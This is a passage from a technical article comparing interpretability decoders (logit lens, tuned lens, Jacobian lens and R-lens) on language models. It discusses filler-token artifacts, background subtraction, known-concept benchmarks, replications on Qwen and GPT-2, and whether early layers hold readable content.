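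Belrose and colleagues found that the lens can echo the input token in BLOOM and OPT 125M. If it repeats each input token, commas will come up as often as the text contains them. A reader can recognise an echo by comparing the top-ranked token with the input at that position.

### How filler tokens can win a test

A small test by a self-described beginner shows how recurring tokens can distort a comparison between decoders. The tester used code written with AI assistance to compare the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For 60 prompts, the tester recorded how highly each lens ranked the token the model went on to predict.

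The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In early layers its median rank for the correct token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 medium the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and nearly tied at the other. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, a task its design should favour.

The tester then looked for flaws in the comparison. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out up to 32 positions at the start of each sequence improved the J-lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but it still did worse at every layer. The improvement may have come from excluding GPT-2's extremely long vectors at the first position, which can distort an average.

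Both lenses add the same output bias, which correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens. When the tester subtracted this bias, the typical rank of the correct token at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Much of the apparent early prediction was therefore a fixed preference for common tokens. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

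When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix, the result seemed to reverse, and the J-lens won at 7 of the 11 layers. It won by listing common tokens regardless of the prompt, and common tokens are often correct. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, all of them generic fillers such as commas and spaces. The tester traced the kept entries to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

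The test is weak evidence against the J-lens in general because it measures prediction of the model's output and covers two small models from a family on which the logit lens works unusually well. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at that task in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the best at finding intermediate concepts, which the GPT-2 test did not examine. The finding about the nine fillers is more useful because a score based on average rank can improve when a decoder stops responding to its input. It therefore makes sense to count how many different tokens a decoder ever ranks first.

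### "Dog" on pictures of cats

A plausible word can recur in the same way as a comma, and it is much harder to spot. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter language model without vision. A small trained network converts each patch of an image into a vector, which the language model processes like a token. A decoder can then turn the activation at each patch into a word.

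On pictures of a dog on grass, the logit lens scored "grass" above "dog" almost everywhere in early layers. On the patches showing the dog, "dog" began to score higher only in the middle layers. This could mean that the language model gradually recognises the dog, or that the lens favours one of the two words regardless of the image.

To separate these explanations, Lee and colleagues used six images of dogs and six of cats, with outlines marking the animals. At each layer they computed

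margin = (share of dog patches where "dog" beats "cat") − (share of cat patches where "dog" beats "cat")

A lens that always ranks "dog" above "cat" gets every dog patch right but has a margin of zero. The logit lens came close to this. On the cat images, it ranked "dog" above "cat" on the cat's own patches until about layer 45 of 78. The lens's margin was weak and unstable before about layer 50, and fell to zero near layer 25 and again around layers 41 to 43.

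Anyone who used the logit lens on only the dog images would have concluded that it had detected the dog early. Any check on a readout therefore needs to include inputs where the word should not appear.

The J-lens already separated the animals at the first layer. It had some advantage, because Lee and colleagues computed it from images passed through the same model, while the logit lens used the unembedding unchanged. In tests on three Qwen3 models smaller than GLM-5.2, the J-lens separated the animals only weakly, and the logit lens did better in late layers. Twelve images is also a small sample, but it is enough to show that a sensible word can rank first where it is irrelevant.

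### Subtracting the background

The margin works by subtracting how often "dog" wins where there is no dog. The same idea applies to the whole vocabulary. A researcher runs the lens over many unrelated texts, averages the probability of each token at each layer, and scores a new readout against that background:

score(v) = log q(v) − log b(v)

Here q(v) is the token's probability in the current readout and b(v) is its background probability at the same layer. With natural logarithms, a comma with a probability of 0.30 against a background of 0.28 scores 0.07. "Mars", with a probability of 0.02 against a background of 0.00002, scores 6.9 because it is a thousand times more likely than usual. The comma ranks above "Mars" in the raw readout but far below it after the correction.

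Because the score divides by the background, a tiny background can make almost any token look important, even one to which the lens gives almost no probability. For example, a rare word fragment with a probability of one in ten million in the readout and a background of one in a hundred billion scores 9.2 and beats "Mars". The background of a rare token is also hard to estimate, since it may depend on a handful of readouts in the sample.

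Smoothing reduces this problem. One method adds a small constant to both probabilities, so that differences far below the constant stop mattering. Another subtracts only a fraction of the background's logarithm, such as half. The table shows both methods applied to the same three tokens.

| Token | Readout | Background | Full subtraction | With 0.0001 added to both | Half subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
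| comma | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.57 |
| "Mars" | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| rare fragment | 0.0000001 | 0.00000000001 | 9.2 | 0.001 | −3.5 |

Both methods rank "Mars" first, but the ranking depends on the size of the constant and the share of the background subtracted. A researcher should choose these values using examples with known content before applying them to unfamiliar ones.

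Experiments by Kobayashi and colleagues offer some indirect support for partial subtraction. Removing all of β from GPT-2 small raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 19.4 to 65.9. Removing too much of β led to more proper nouns, repetition and ungrammatical text. In GPT-2 large, halving β made the text more varied and raised perplexity only from 12.7 to 12.9. These experiments tested the model's output rather than readouts from middle layers, but a correction for common words can go too far in both cases.

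The choice of background text also matters, because Nielsen and colleagues found that hubs depend on what the model is reading. For Pythia's predictions on a mixed collection of text, hubs correlated with token frequency at 0.71 when the frequencies came from that collection, but at only 0.25 when they came from a collection of books. A background of novels would therefore leave many of the standing tokens in a readout of computer code. A background that matches the text too closely would lower the scores of relevant tokens as well. If the background consisted of astronomy articles in which "Mars" averaged 0.01, the score for "Mars" in the example would fall from 6.9 to 0.7. For an audit, a suitable background might be similar conversations without the behaviour under investigation.

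Subtraction corrects only for tokens that recur. It doesn't remove a one-off noise token such as "vah", and may even raise its score, because the token is rare in the background. Chance matches like this need a separate baseline. Subtraction also fails to remove echoes of uncommon input words and final answers that the tuned lens shows too early.

### Deleting recurring words

A simpler remedy is to remove the recurring words from the list. Gurnee and colleagues did this with the template lens, an experimental decoder for words that span several tokens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected short passages in which that word would come next and averaged the model's activations at the ends of those passages. They then subtracted the average for all the other words and adjusted for how the activations vary. This vector is the word's template, and the lens scores a new activation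 by how strongly it points along each template.

A small set of words ranked near the top on a large share of transcripts where they had no apparent relevance. Filtering them out worked well, but Gurnee and colleagues call it "not a principled approach".

The same words recurred even though the method already subtracts an average. This may be because it subtracts the average from the templates but not from the activations that the lens later reads. The average activation in the transcripts could then still raise some words' scores by a constant amount. Subtracting each word's average score over unrelated transcripts would test this explanation.

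Deletion needs no estimate of tiny probabilities and doesn't inflate rare words, but it prevents the lens from reporting a deleted word even when that word matters. If a word's probability rose from a background of 0.05 to 0.60, it would score 2.5 under background subtraction but would not appear at all under deletion. In an audit, that could hide the word the auditor is looking for, so researchers who delete words should at least publish the list.

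## Do the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens remove false readouts?

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) change the decoder by placing a linear map between the activation and the unembedding, whereas subtracting a background and deleting recurring words correct a readout after it has been decoded. The tuned lens has much less bias than the logit lens, but it often shows the model's upcoming answer instead of the steps leading to it. The J-lens finds more of those steps, but its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and some readouts from later layers make no sense.

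### How the tuned lens works

Belrose and colleagues first corrected the logit lens by adding a constant vector b_ℓ to the activation. The tuned lens also multiplies the activation by a matrix A_ℓ, and each layer has its own matrix and vector:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector stands in for the average update from later layers, and the matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those that the unembedding expects. Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust only A_ℓ and b_ℓ. They minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction p and the lens's prediction q_ℓ:

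loss_ℓ = E[ Σ_v p(v) log (p(v) / q_ℓ(v)) ]

Here E is the average over positions in the text. The decoder bias uses the same divergence but averages the predictions before comparing them, so a lens can have no bias and still have a high loss.

The tuned lens learns to match the model's own prediction rather than the next word in the text, so training doesn't reward it for learning things about language that the model hasn't learned. Training starts with A_ℓ as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so the lens begins as a logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total.

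On 16.4 million tokens of other text, the tuned lens had a much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models tested, and its bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B was far smaller. It also gave interpretable predictions in that model before layer 21, where the logit lens gave none. A tuned lens can transfer between related models. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. The transferred lens diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text more than a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

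All these measurements test how well the lens predicts the model's output. They don't show whether the lens reveals what the model computes before it produces that output.

### "Red" before "Mars"

A lens with this training objective scores best when it predicts the model's output as early as possible. That explains why, on the planet prompt, its top word is "red" rather than "Mars" from 38% of the model's depth onward.

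The tuned lens may give an early "red" before the model has worked out the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens predicts what kind of token is coming and then gives the most likely token of that kind. The wording of the prompt implies that a colour comes next, and red is a common one. A matching prompt about a planet of another colour would help to test this. If the lens still gave "red" at 38% of the depth, the "red" for Mars would be a guess about colours in general that happens to be correct.

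The same habit appears on other prompts in their comparison:

| Prompt | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the fourth planet | fragments, then "Mars" and "red" | "red" | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | "opposite", then "big" or "large" | the Chinese answer | the same words as the logit lens, and "Chinese" |
| Letters of a fluorescent protein's sequence | mostly noise | the next letter | a series of relevant concepts |
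| A face drawn with keyboard characters | mostly noise | blank space | a series of relevant concepts |

Blank space is an accurate prediction where the drawing continues with a blank, but it doesn't show that the model has recognised a face. Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the weaknesses of the two older lenses, so the table doesn't indicate how common each problem is.

### How the J-lens works

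The J-lens does not learn to predict anything. It measures how a small change to an activation would change the model's final activations. If a researcher adds a tiny vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, the final vector at position t′ changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is the Jacobian, a square matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is how much coordinate i of the final vector changes per unit change in coordinate j of the activation. A change at position t can affect only that position and later ones.

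Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over source positions, over the same and all later target positions, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, which resemble the text used to train the model:

J_ℓ = E_{t, t′≥t, prompt} [∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

This gives one matrix per layer. The lens applies it to the activation and then decodes as usual:

JLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this formula is the logit lens. *JLence*, an independent reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models, confirmed that the two lenses give exactly the same scores in this case.

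The formula contains no counterpart to the tuned lens's b_ℓ. A full linear approximation of the final activation would need one. If a_ℓ is the average activation at layer ℓ and a_final is the average final activation, the approximation is

h_final ≈ a_final + J_ℓ (h_ℓ − a_ℓ) = J_ℓ h_ℓ + (a_final − J_ℓ a_ℓ)

The J-lens keeps J_ℓ h_ℓ and drops the constant in the last brackets. It therefore corrects for the change of coordinates between layers but not for the average update, which the logit lens also omits. This omission could make some tokens recur in its readouts. A researcher can measure and subtract its background, as with the logit lens.

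On the planet prompt, the J-lens gives "color" first, then "Mars" in higher layers, then "red", which is a sensible order for working out the answer. *J-Space* reports a similar gain on the spider prompt in Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" enters the J-lens readout at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens shows "spider". At layer 25 the readout shifts to "legs" and "claws".

The J-lens can also show an answer early. The *JLence* reproduction used a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, so the intermediate concept is "France" and the answer is "Paris". In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st at layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens ranked it below 50,000th in the middle of the model. In Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 of 42, with "France" just below it.

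"Rome", "Venice" and "Italy" also appeared in the middle layers, along with the row of underscores that marks a blank in an exam question. The underscores are easy to dismiss, but a reader who didn't know the correct answer could think the model had identified the country as Italy.

### Why a derivative picks up fewer correlations

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, explains the difference by comparing the tuned lens to linear regression. A regression predicts what the final layer usually contains when the current activation contains "basketball", including associated ideas that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian lens instead uses the derivative, which estimates which words the model would become more likely to produce if the activation contained very slightly more "basketball". A change that small does not set off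 new processing in later layers, so the result stays closer to what the activation contains now.

A regression and a derivative can give different results. Suppose that an activation contains "Mars" with a strength of either 0 or 1, and that a later unit adds "red" with a strength of 1 whenever the strength of "Mars" exceeds 0.5. "Red" then always accompanies "Mars" at the final layer, so a regression has a slope of 1 and decodes "Mars" partly as "red". The derivative is zero at both strengths, because a small change from either 0 or 1 does not cross the threshold.

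Other parts of the text can also create correlations. In an article about Mars, the surrounding words may make "red" likely regardless of what the current activation contains. A regression attributes this effect to the activation. A derivative measures the effect of changing only that activation, with the activations at earlier positions held fixed.

The two methods do not always disagree. Gurnee and colleagues cite a result called Stein's lemma when they discuss the template lens, their decoder for words of several tokens. If an activation x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and a quantity g depends only on x, then

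E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[(x − μ) g(x)]

The left side is the average derivative, and the right side is the slopes a linear regression would find. The two sides differ in practice because activations are not Gaussian and the model's output also depends on other positions. In the threshold example, the activation takes only two values, so its distribution is far from Gaussian.

The template lens follows the right side of the equation, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it, too, sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. This supports Nanda's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the tuned lens is trained only to predict the next token, while the J-lens also includes effects on later tokens. That difference may matter as much as the choice between regression and derivative. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position do only slightly better than the logit lens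 on tests with known concepts. Training a tuned lens to match later outputs as well would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Averaging the derivative over many passages also helps separate "Mars" from "red". Later layers turn "Mars" into "red" on the planet prompt, so a derivative taken on that prompt alone could mix the two. Suppose the effect of "Mars" on "red" is 1 in passages that call for a planet's colour and 0 elsewhere. If one passage in a thousand calls for it, the average effect is 0.001. A "Mars" activation should make the model more likely to output "Mars" in many more contexts, so averaging reduces that effect much less.

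But averaging can cancel real effects. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* addresses this by sorting each layer's activations into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobian separately for each cluster, and combining the results with positive or negative weights.

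### The test on known concepts

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. Each concept was a single token, and they looked for it at one chosen position in each prompt. The table gives an example of each kind of prompt, some taken from similar tests in *R-Lens*, and shows how far the J-lens led the logit lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

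| Prompt set | Example | Concept to find | J-lens lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | the colour of the fourth planet | "Mars" | modest |
| Association | strangers whisper and hold up phones when a woman goes shopping | "fame" | modest |
| Multilingual | the opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | "small" | substantial |
| Order of operations | a sum with several steps | a partial result | substantial |
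| Poetry | the first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | a rhyme such as "dog" | substantial |
| Typo | "resturant" | "restaurant" | substantial |

Pass@k is the share of concepts that a lens recovers, meaning that the concept is among the lens's top k tokens in at least one layer. To get a single score, Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. For example, a lens that recovers 40% of concepts at k = 1, 60% at k = 10 and 80% at k = 100 would score about 0.6 over that range.

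The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens scored lowest. On association and poetry, the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. The readouts came from a full stop in the association prompts and a line break in the poetry prompts, where the next token has little to do with the concept.

The test counts a concept as found if it appears at any layer, so it may understate how much the J-lens helps in the middle of the model. The logit lens gets full credit for finding "Mars" late, even if it gave only fragments at the layers where the J-lens had already found it. Nanda similarly argues that intermediate concepts probably remain in the late layers that the logit lens reads well.

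A more serious problem for judging false readouts is that the scoring rewards hits but does not penalise irrelevant words. A lens could rank "Mars" first at one of the 25 layers Gurnee and colleagues report, rank unrelated fragments first at the other 24, and still get full marks for that prompt. Every prompt also contains a concept to find, so the test never shows what the lens outputs when there is none. The J-lens is better at finding known concepts, but the test does not measure how often an unexpected word in its readout is real. Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and would like more data on their rate.

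### The same lens can be best and worst

When Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses on predicting the model's next token, the order reversed. The tuned lens did best at every depth, as its training would suggest. The J-lens did worst, and through most of the model its predictions diverged further from the final output than those of the uncorrected logit lens. They call this "a feature rather than a defect".

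They reason that a good prediction of the next token and a good description of the activation's current contents are often different words. At the end of a line of poetry, a lens that gives a line break predicts the next token correctly but misses the planned rhyme. The J-lens also averages over effects on every later position in a passage, so the next token is only one of up to 128 outputs included in the average. Its lower score shows that it predicts the next token poorly, which matters to someone who wants to know what the model will output. But the score is little evidence about whether the word the J-lens ranks first is in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues' intervention experiments test that more directly, and the J-lens also did better in those.

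Which lens does better at this task also depends on the model. In the *JLence* reproduction, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens's top token at layer 19 matched the model's final choice 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. In Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens did better at layers 19 to 26 and worse after that. The logit lens did better in the GPT-2 comparison in *J-Lens*, which was the same kind of test.

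### The replication on Qwen

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model, so independent tests on open models are especially useful. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 passages of 128 tokens. They skipped the first four tokens of each passage because the activations there have unusually large norms.

They wrote new prompts suited to this smaller model's abilities and measured success with the harmonic mean of the concept's ranks, which gives great weight to the best results. If a concept ranks 1st, 10th and 1,000th on three prompts, the harmonic mean is about 2.7, whereas the ordinary mean is 337. The lens can therefore score well even if it misses the concept on many prompts.

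The multilingual and typo results replicated. The association scores looked poor, but Nanda still counts this test as a success because each prompt allowed only one correct word and, on inspection, related words ranked much higher than others. The objection to the scoring is reasonable, but inspection is weaker evidence than a score, because someone who knows the intended concept can easily find a related word in a long list.

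The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate. Nanda suggests that experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities could be responsible. If Qwen does not plan its rhymes in advance, the lens would have no planned rhyme to find, and the failure would be due to the model rather than the lens.

Nanda doubts the multihop result, which seemed positive at first. Swapping the intermediate concept in Qwen's activations for another changed the answer, but swapping the answer's own direction worked better throughout. Some prompts used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. An activation that contained only "Paris" could then also score highly for "France". For example, if the two directions have equal length and a cosine of 0.6, an activation pointing exactly along "Paris" that gives "Paris" a logit of 20 would give "France" a logit of 12, enough to outrank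 most unrelated tokens.

A reader would see "France" near the top and conclude that the model had first identified the country, although the word was only a by-product of the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this in Claude and found evidence against it, so the problem may be limited to Qwen or to easy prompts. A test should use intermediate concepts less closely related to their answers, such as "spider" for the answer "eight", to reduce the risk.

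### Readouts that nobody can explain

Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens works well between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that its top tokens in those layers usually name something relevant to the task. At some positions, though, they could not interpret the top tokens. They have not measured how often this happens, and they give three possible reasons: noise from averaging the Jacobians, concepts that no single token can name, and real content that they failed to recognise.

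A concept whose name is longer than one token can appear as fragments that look like noise. In one test, the J-lens gave "phot" when the intermediate concept was "photosynthesis". For "blackmail", it gave "black" and "ext", the second perhaps from "extortion". Someone who already suspects blackmail can put these together, but "black" alone suggests a colour. The template lens gave both full words.

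Nanda's group found a possible case of unrecognised content. On Qwen, the J-lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence" while the model was processing English text. These tokens appeared on line breaks in poems, in crossword clues and on a string of gibberish, so they could be mistaken for background tokens that appear whatever the input. But they were much rarer in Wikipedia articles, and less common when added text made the meaning clear. The group suspects that they appear when Qwen is working out how to interpret an ambiguous passage. The finding is preliminary, but a researcher who had deleted these recurring tokens would have missed it.

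Each of the three explanations calls for a different check. If a puzzling token is noise from averaging, it should change when a researcher rebuilds the lens from other passages. If it is a fragment of a longer word, a decoder for longer words may complete it. A researcher may also find what the other texts in which the token appears have in common by comparing them.

### Noise from building the lens

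The standard J-lens leaves out the model's last layer to reduce noise, but averaging the Jacobians can also add noise. The Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed: a few are far larger than the rest and can dominate the average. If one entry of the matrix is 0.01 in 999 passages and 50 in one other, the mean is about 0.06, six times the typical value. With ten passages, the same outlier would raise the mean to about 5. Every activation with a large value in the corresponding coordinate would then push the readout towards the same tokens, whatever the text was about.

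Gurnee and colleagues tried to remedy this by using medians instead of means, and by leaving out passages with very large Jacobians, positions with very long activations and the first few tokens of each passage. Results were similar across their main versions, with the mean slightly better. They also found that a J-lens built from only ten passages beat both other lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and that adding passages improved it modestly. However, these scores do not penalise irrelevant tokens, so they could fail to reflect much of the noise that a small sample adds. In the *JLence* reproduction, early layers were noisy with small samples and visibly cleaner with a larger one.

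The sample can also affect how confident a readout looks. When *JLence* asked Qwen2.5-7B what it was afraid of, the model answered "Darkness", while the J-lens showed the Chinese word for "unknown". The probability of that word was about 0.4 with a small sample of text and about 0.7 with a larger one. In the same reproduction, Google's Gemma-2-9b-it answered "Assistant" when asked who it was, but the J-lens gave "ChatGPT", a competitor's product, with a probability of 0.95. *JLence* attributes this to the model's training data and calls such results anecdotal. The high probability does not show whether the readout reflects a belief about the model's identity or an association between chatbots and the best-known one.

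Mistakes in building the lens can be even harder to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a collection of lenses for an open model, went through four wrong versions before a correct one. One pitfall was that "layer ℓ" can mean the residual stream before or after that layer. All four versions gave plausible numbers and sensible patterns across tokens, and only comparison with a published lens revealed the errors.

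## Are the early layers empty, or does the decoder fail to read them?

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, even the J-lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens may work too poorly at these depths to pick up content that is there, or that the activations may hold nothing that a linear decoder could put into words and that also affects what the model does. Even in the second case, the early layers would not be empty, because later layers compute everything from their output. If the lens is the problem, an auditor who fails to find a word in an early layer has little evidence that the model lacks the concept.

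### Comparing the lenses with each other

Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on ordinary text and measured how often each pair ranked the same token first. They also compared the vectors that the lenses use for the same token. This vector is the token's row in W_U for the logit lens and in W_U J_ℓ for the J-lens.

In the first third of the model's depth, the three lenses almost never agree on the top token, and the J-lens's vectors are almost at right angles to those of the other two. Between about 38% and 58% of the depth, the cosine between the J-lens's and the logit lens's vectors rises to around 0.7, but the two lenses still rarely agree on the top token. Their readouts converge from about 62% onward, and all three lenses agree in the last few layers.

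Two lenses with similar vectors can still rank different tokens first by chance. Suppose an activation is a random direction, unrelated to any token, and the two lenses' vectors for each token have a cosine of 0.7. The logits from the two lenses then correlate at about 0.7. A token that ranks first by chance in one lens, at 4.3 standard deviations, typically reaches only 3.0 in the other, where about 170 of 128,000 tokens score higher. Real content at 10 standard deviations in one lens would reach about 7 in the other and still rank first. Agreement between the lenses is therefore evidence that the top token reflects strong real content rather than chance.

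Disagreement between lenses is therefore a practical sign of an underdetermined layer, and testing for it requires no labels. But lenses can also agree by chance. If one lens ranks a comma first at 30% of positions and another does so at 20%, they will agree on the comma at 6% of positions by chance alone. Two lenses built in nearly the same way will also agree, whether or not they are right. The tuned lens is a poor choice for comparison with the J-lens because it predicts the model's upcoming output, so the two disagree even in later layers where the J-lens works well.

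Disagreement between readouts doesn't show whether the early layers are empty or the decoder fails to read them. On the planet prompt, the J-lens finds "color" at depths where the logit lens gives only fragments. With only the logit lens, researchers might have called those layers empty too.

### A tuned lens that ignores its input

The tuned lens gives sensible-looking words in early layers, which might seem to show that those layers hold readable content. But in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost all that separates it from the logit lens is its learned constant b_ℓ:

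TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) ≈ LogitLens(h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens is ignoring its input there.

Activations are shorter in early layers, so the activation can be a small part of the sum. Suppose two unrelated texts give activations at right angles to each other and to b_ℓ, and b_ℓ is five times as long as each activation. After the lens adds b_ℓ, the two vectors have a cosine of 25/26, or about 0.96, so the lens decodes nearly the same vector for both texts.

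A confident readout from such a layer can come from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every text, or from the part that the logit lens would also decode, which yields only noise there. Neither gives a reason to believe that the activation encodes the top-ranked word. A researcher can check whether the constant is responsible by decoding b_ℓ alone. If the same token ranks first, the activation wasn't needed to put it there.

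This doesn't explain why the tuned lens produces an early "red" on the planet prompt, starting just above this range. A constant could not produce a colour only on prompts about colours.

An earlier reading can also be less useful for choosing where to intervene. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) looked for the layer at which adding a vector to the activations of Gemma-2-2B changes its output most. For analogies this was layer 24, and the logit lens indicated the same layer. The tuned lens indicated layer 21, where adding the vector had only 8% as much effect.

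### What the layer statistics measure

Gurnee and colleagues computed several statistics at each depth, and all of them change about a third of the way through the model. This suggests that something new begins there, but each statistic could have the same early value even if the early layers held content.

Excess kurtosis measures whether a few logits stand far above the rest. For V tokens whose logits have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

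κ = (1/V) Σ_i ((z_i − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis (κ) is zero for a bell curve, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change it. The J-lens's readouts have a κ near zero through the first third of the layers, as random directions would. However, κ is an average over the whole vocabulary, so a single strong word may have little effect on it. Among 128,000 tokens, one word at 10 standard deviations adds only about 0.08, though chance would practically never produce such a score. One at 20 standard deviations adds about 1.2. A κ near zero therefore rules out many strong words or a few extreme ones, but not one moderately strong word.

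Another statistic measures how often the top token stays the same at nearby positions in the text, compared with shuffled positions to correct for tokens that are common everywhere. In early layers this persistence is near the shuffled level. It rises sharply in the same layers as the kurtosis and falls again near the output. But the current token changes at almost every position, so a lens that decoded it perfectly would also show little persistence. The measure detects topics that persist across positions but would miss content about single words.

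The effective dimension is the share of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the J-lens's token vectors. It is small in early layers. This describes the decoder, not the activations it reads. In the extreme case, J_ℓ would have only one input direction v and one output direction u:

J_ℓ h = (v · h) u

Normalisation removes the size of v · h and keeps only its sign, so the lens could give only two readouts for any text, one for u and one for −u. The real matrices are less extreme, but a decoder with few directions can't distinguish many words.

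The last statistic counts how many of the J-lens's token vectors are active at once. The researchers rebuild each activation from a growing number of these vectors and stop when adding another helps less than adding a random direction would. The count is near zero in the first third of the layers and then settles at around 25. But if the J-lens vectors occupy only a small part of the space, they will rebuild most activations badly even when those activations contain information.

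Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran a similar count on Qwen3.6-27B with a prompt about what the largest land animal eats. Related words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply, such as "mammal" and "vegetation", had a count of zero below layer 20 of 64. The count was zero because the words' coefficients fell below the study's cutoff, not because of which words the procedure selected. A count of zero can therefore mean that the related content is either weak or absent.

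Gurnee and colleagues themselves warn that the whole pattern could be an artifact, since every statistic depends on the J-lens. Results from the R-lens, a variant with a different backward pass, partly support this worry. When its developers compared token vectors between the layers of Qwen3.6-27B, they found two or three bands of layers with the R-lens and four or five with the J-lens.

### Mixing two countries

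One experiment measures the change without using a lens. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two country names. If e_A and e_B are the input vectors for the two names, the blend is

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and moved α from 0 to 1. At each layer they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for country B to its value for country A:

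share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

In early layers, the share is roughly proportional to the blend, so an even blend gives a share near 0.5. From about 38% of the depth onward, the activation is close to one country or the other and switches between them at some value of α. For the most ambiguous blends, the model settles on country A in some sentences and country B in others.

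The jump supports the view that the model itself changes at this depth. The range of α over which the activation crosses from one country to the other narrows steadily between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth, so the change is less abrupt than a single boundary suggests. Part of the effect may come from how the model handles unfamiliar input, since blended names never occur in ordinary text.

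The experiment also suggests that the early layers aren't empty, since an activation that changes in proportion to the blend carries information about which country the input names. With unblended names, the J-lens starts to rank the country highly after only a few layers. So the early layers hold at least the current word, and even the J-lens can sometimes read it.

### How averaging hides content

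Averaging derivatives can cancel real effects, which is one way for the J-lens to miss early content. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, break down how strongly the lens responds to a direction v:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final activations. The factor ρ_τ, between 0 and 1, measures how consistent this effect is across later positions, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across texts. A direction with an effect of 10 and consistencies of 0.5 and 0.1 gets a response of 0.5. A direction with an effect of 1 and two consistencies of 0.9 gets 0.81, so the lens responds to it more strongly, although its effect is a tenth the size.

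A document's topic tends to have a steady effect over many positions, while the type of the current word matters only briefly. Early activations contain much of this short-lived information. They also have the most layers ahead of them, and so the most opportunities for the same change to have effects in different directions in different texts.

Wang and Reid measured the resulting cancellation. In Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs its layers repeatedly, single-text Jacobians close to the target layer have a typical size of 1.3 to 1.5. The averaged Jacobian shrinks to between 0.13 and 0.3 across more than one full run of the layers. The ordinary Qwen model shows a similar decline, but its J-lens could still carry the concept "Italy" across 39 layers, so a weaker average doesn't always remove a particular word.

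*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes building the lens from the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians only, and treating the rest as noise. That may make the readout cleaner, but it won't recover an effect that reverses from one text to another.

### The R-lens changes only the backward pass

The R-lens is meant to reduce errors that build up when the calculation runs backward through many layers. It changes the derivatives at three places but does not change the model's own computation. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of published lenses, describes the values in the forward pass as bit-identical for the J-lens and the R-lens.

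The first is normalisation, which removes a vector's length, so the ordinary derivative along the vector's own direction is zero. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant, which makes the derivative along that direction nonzero.

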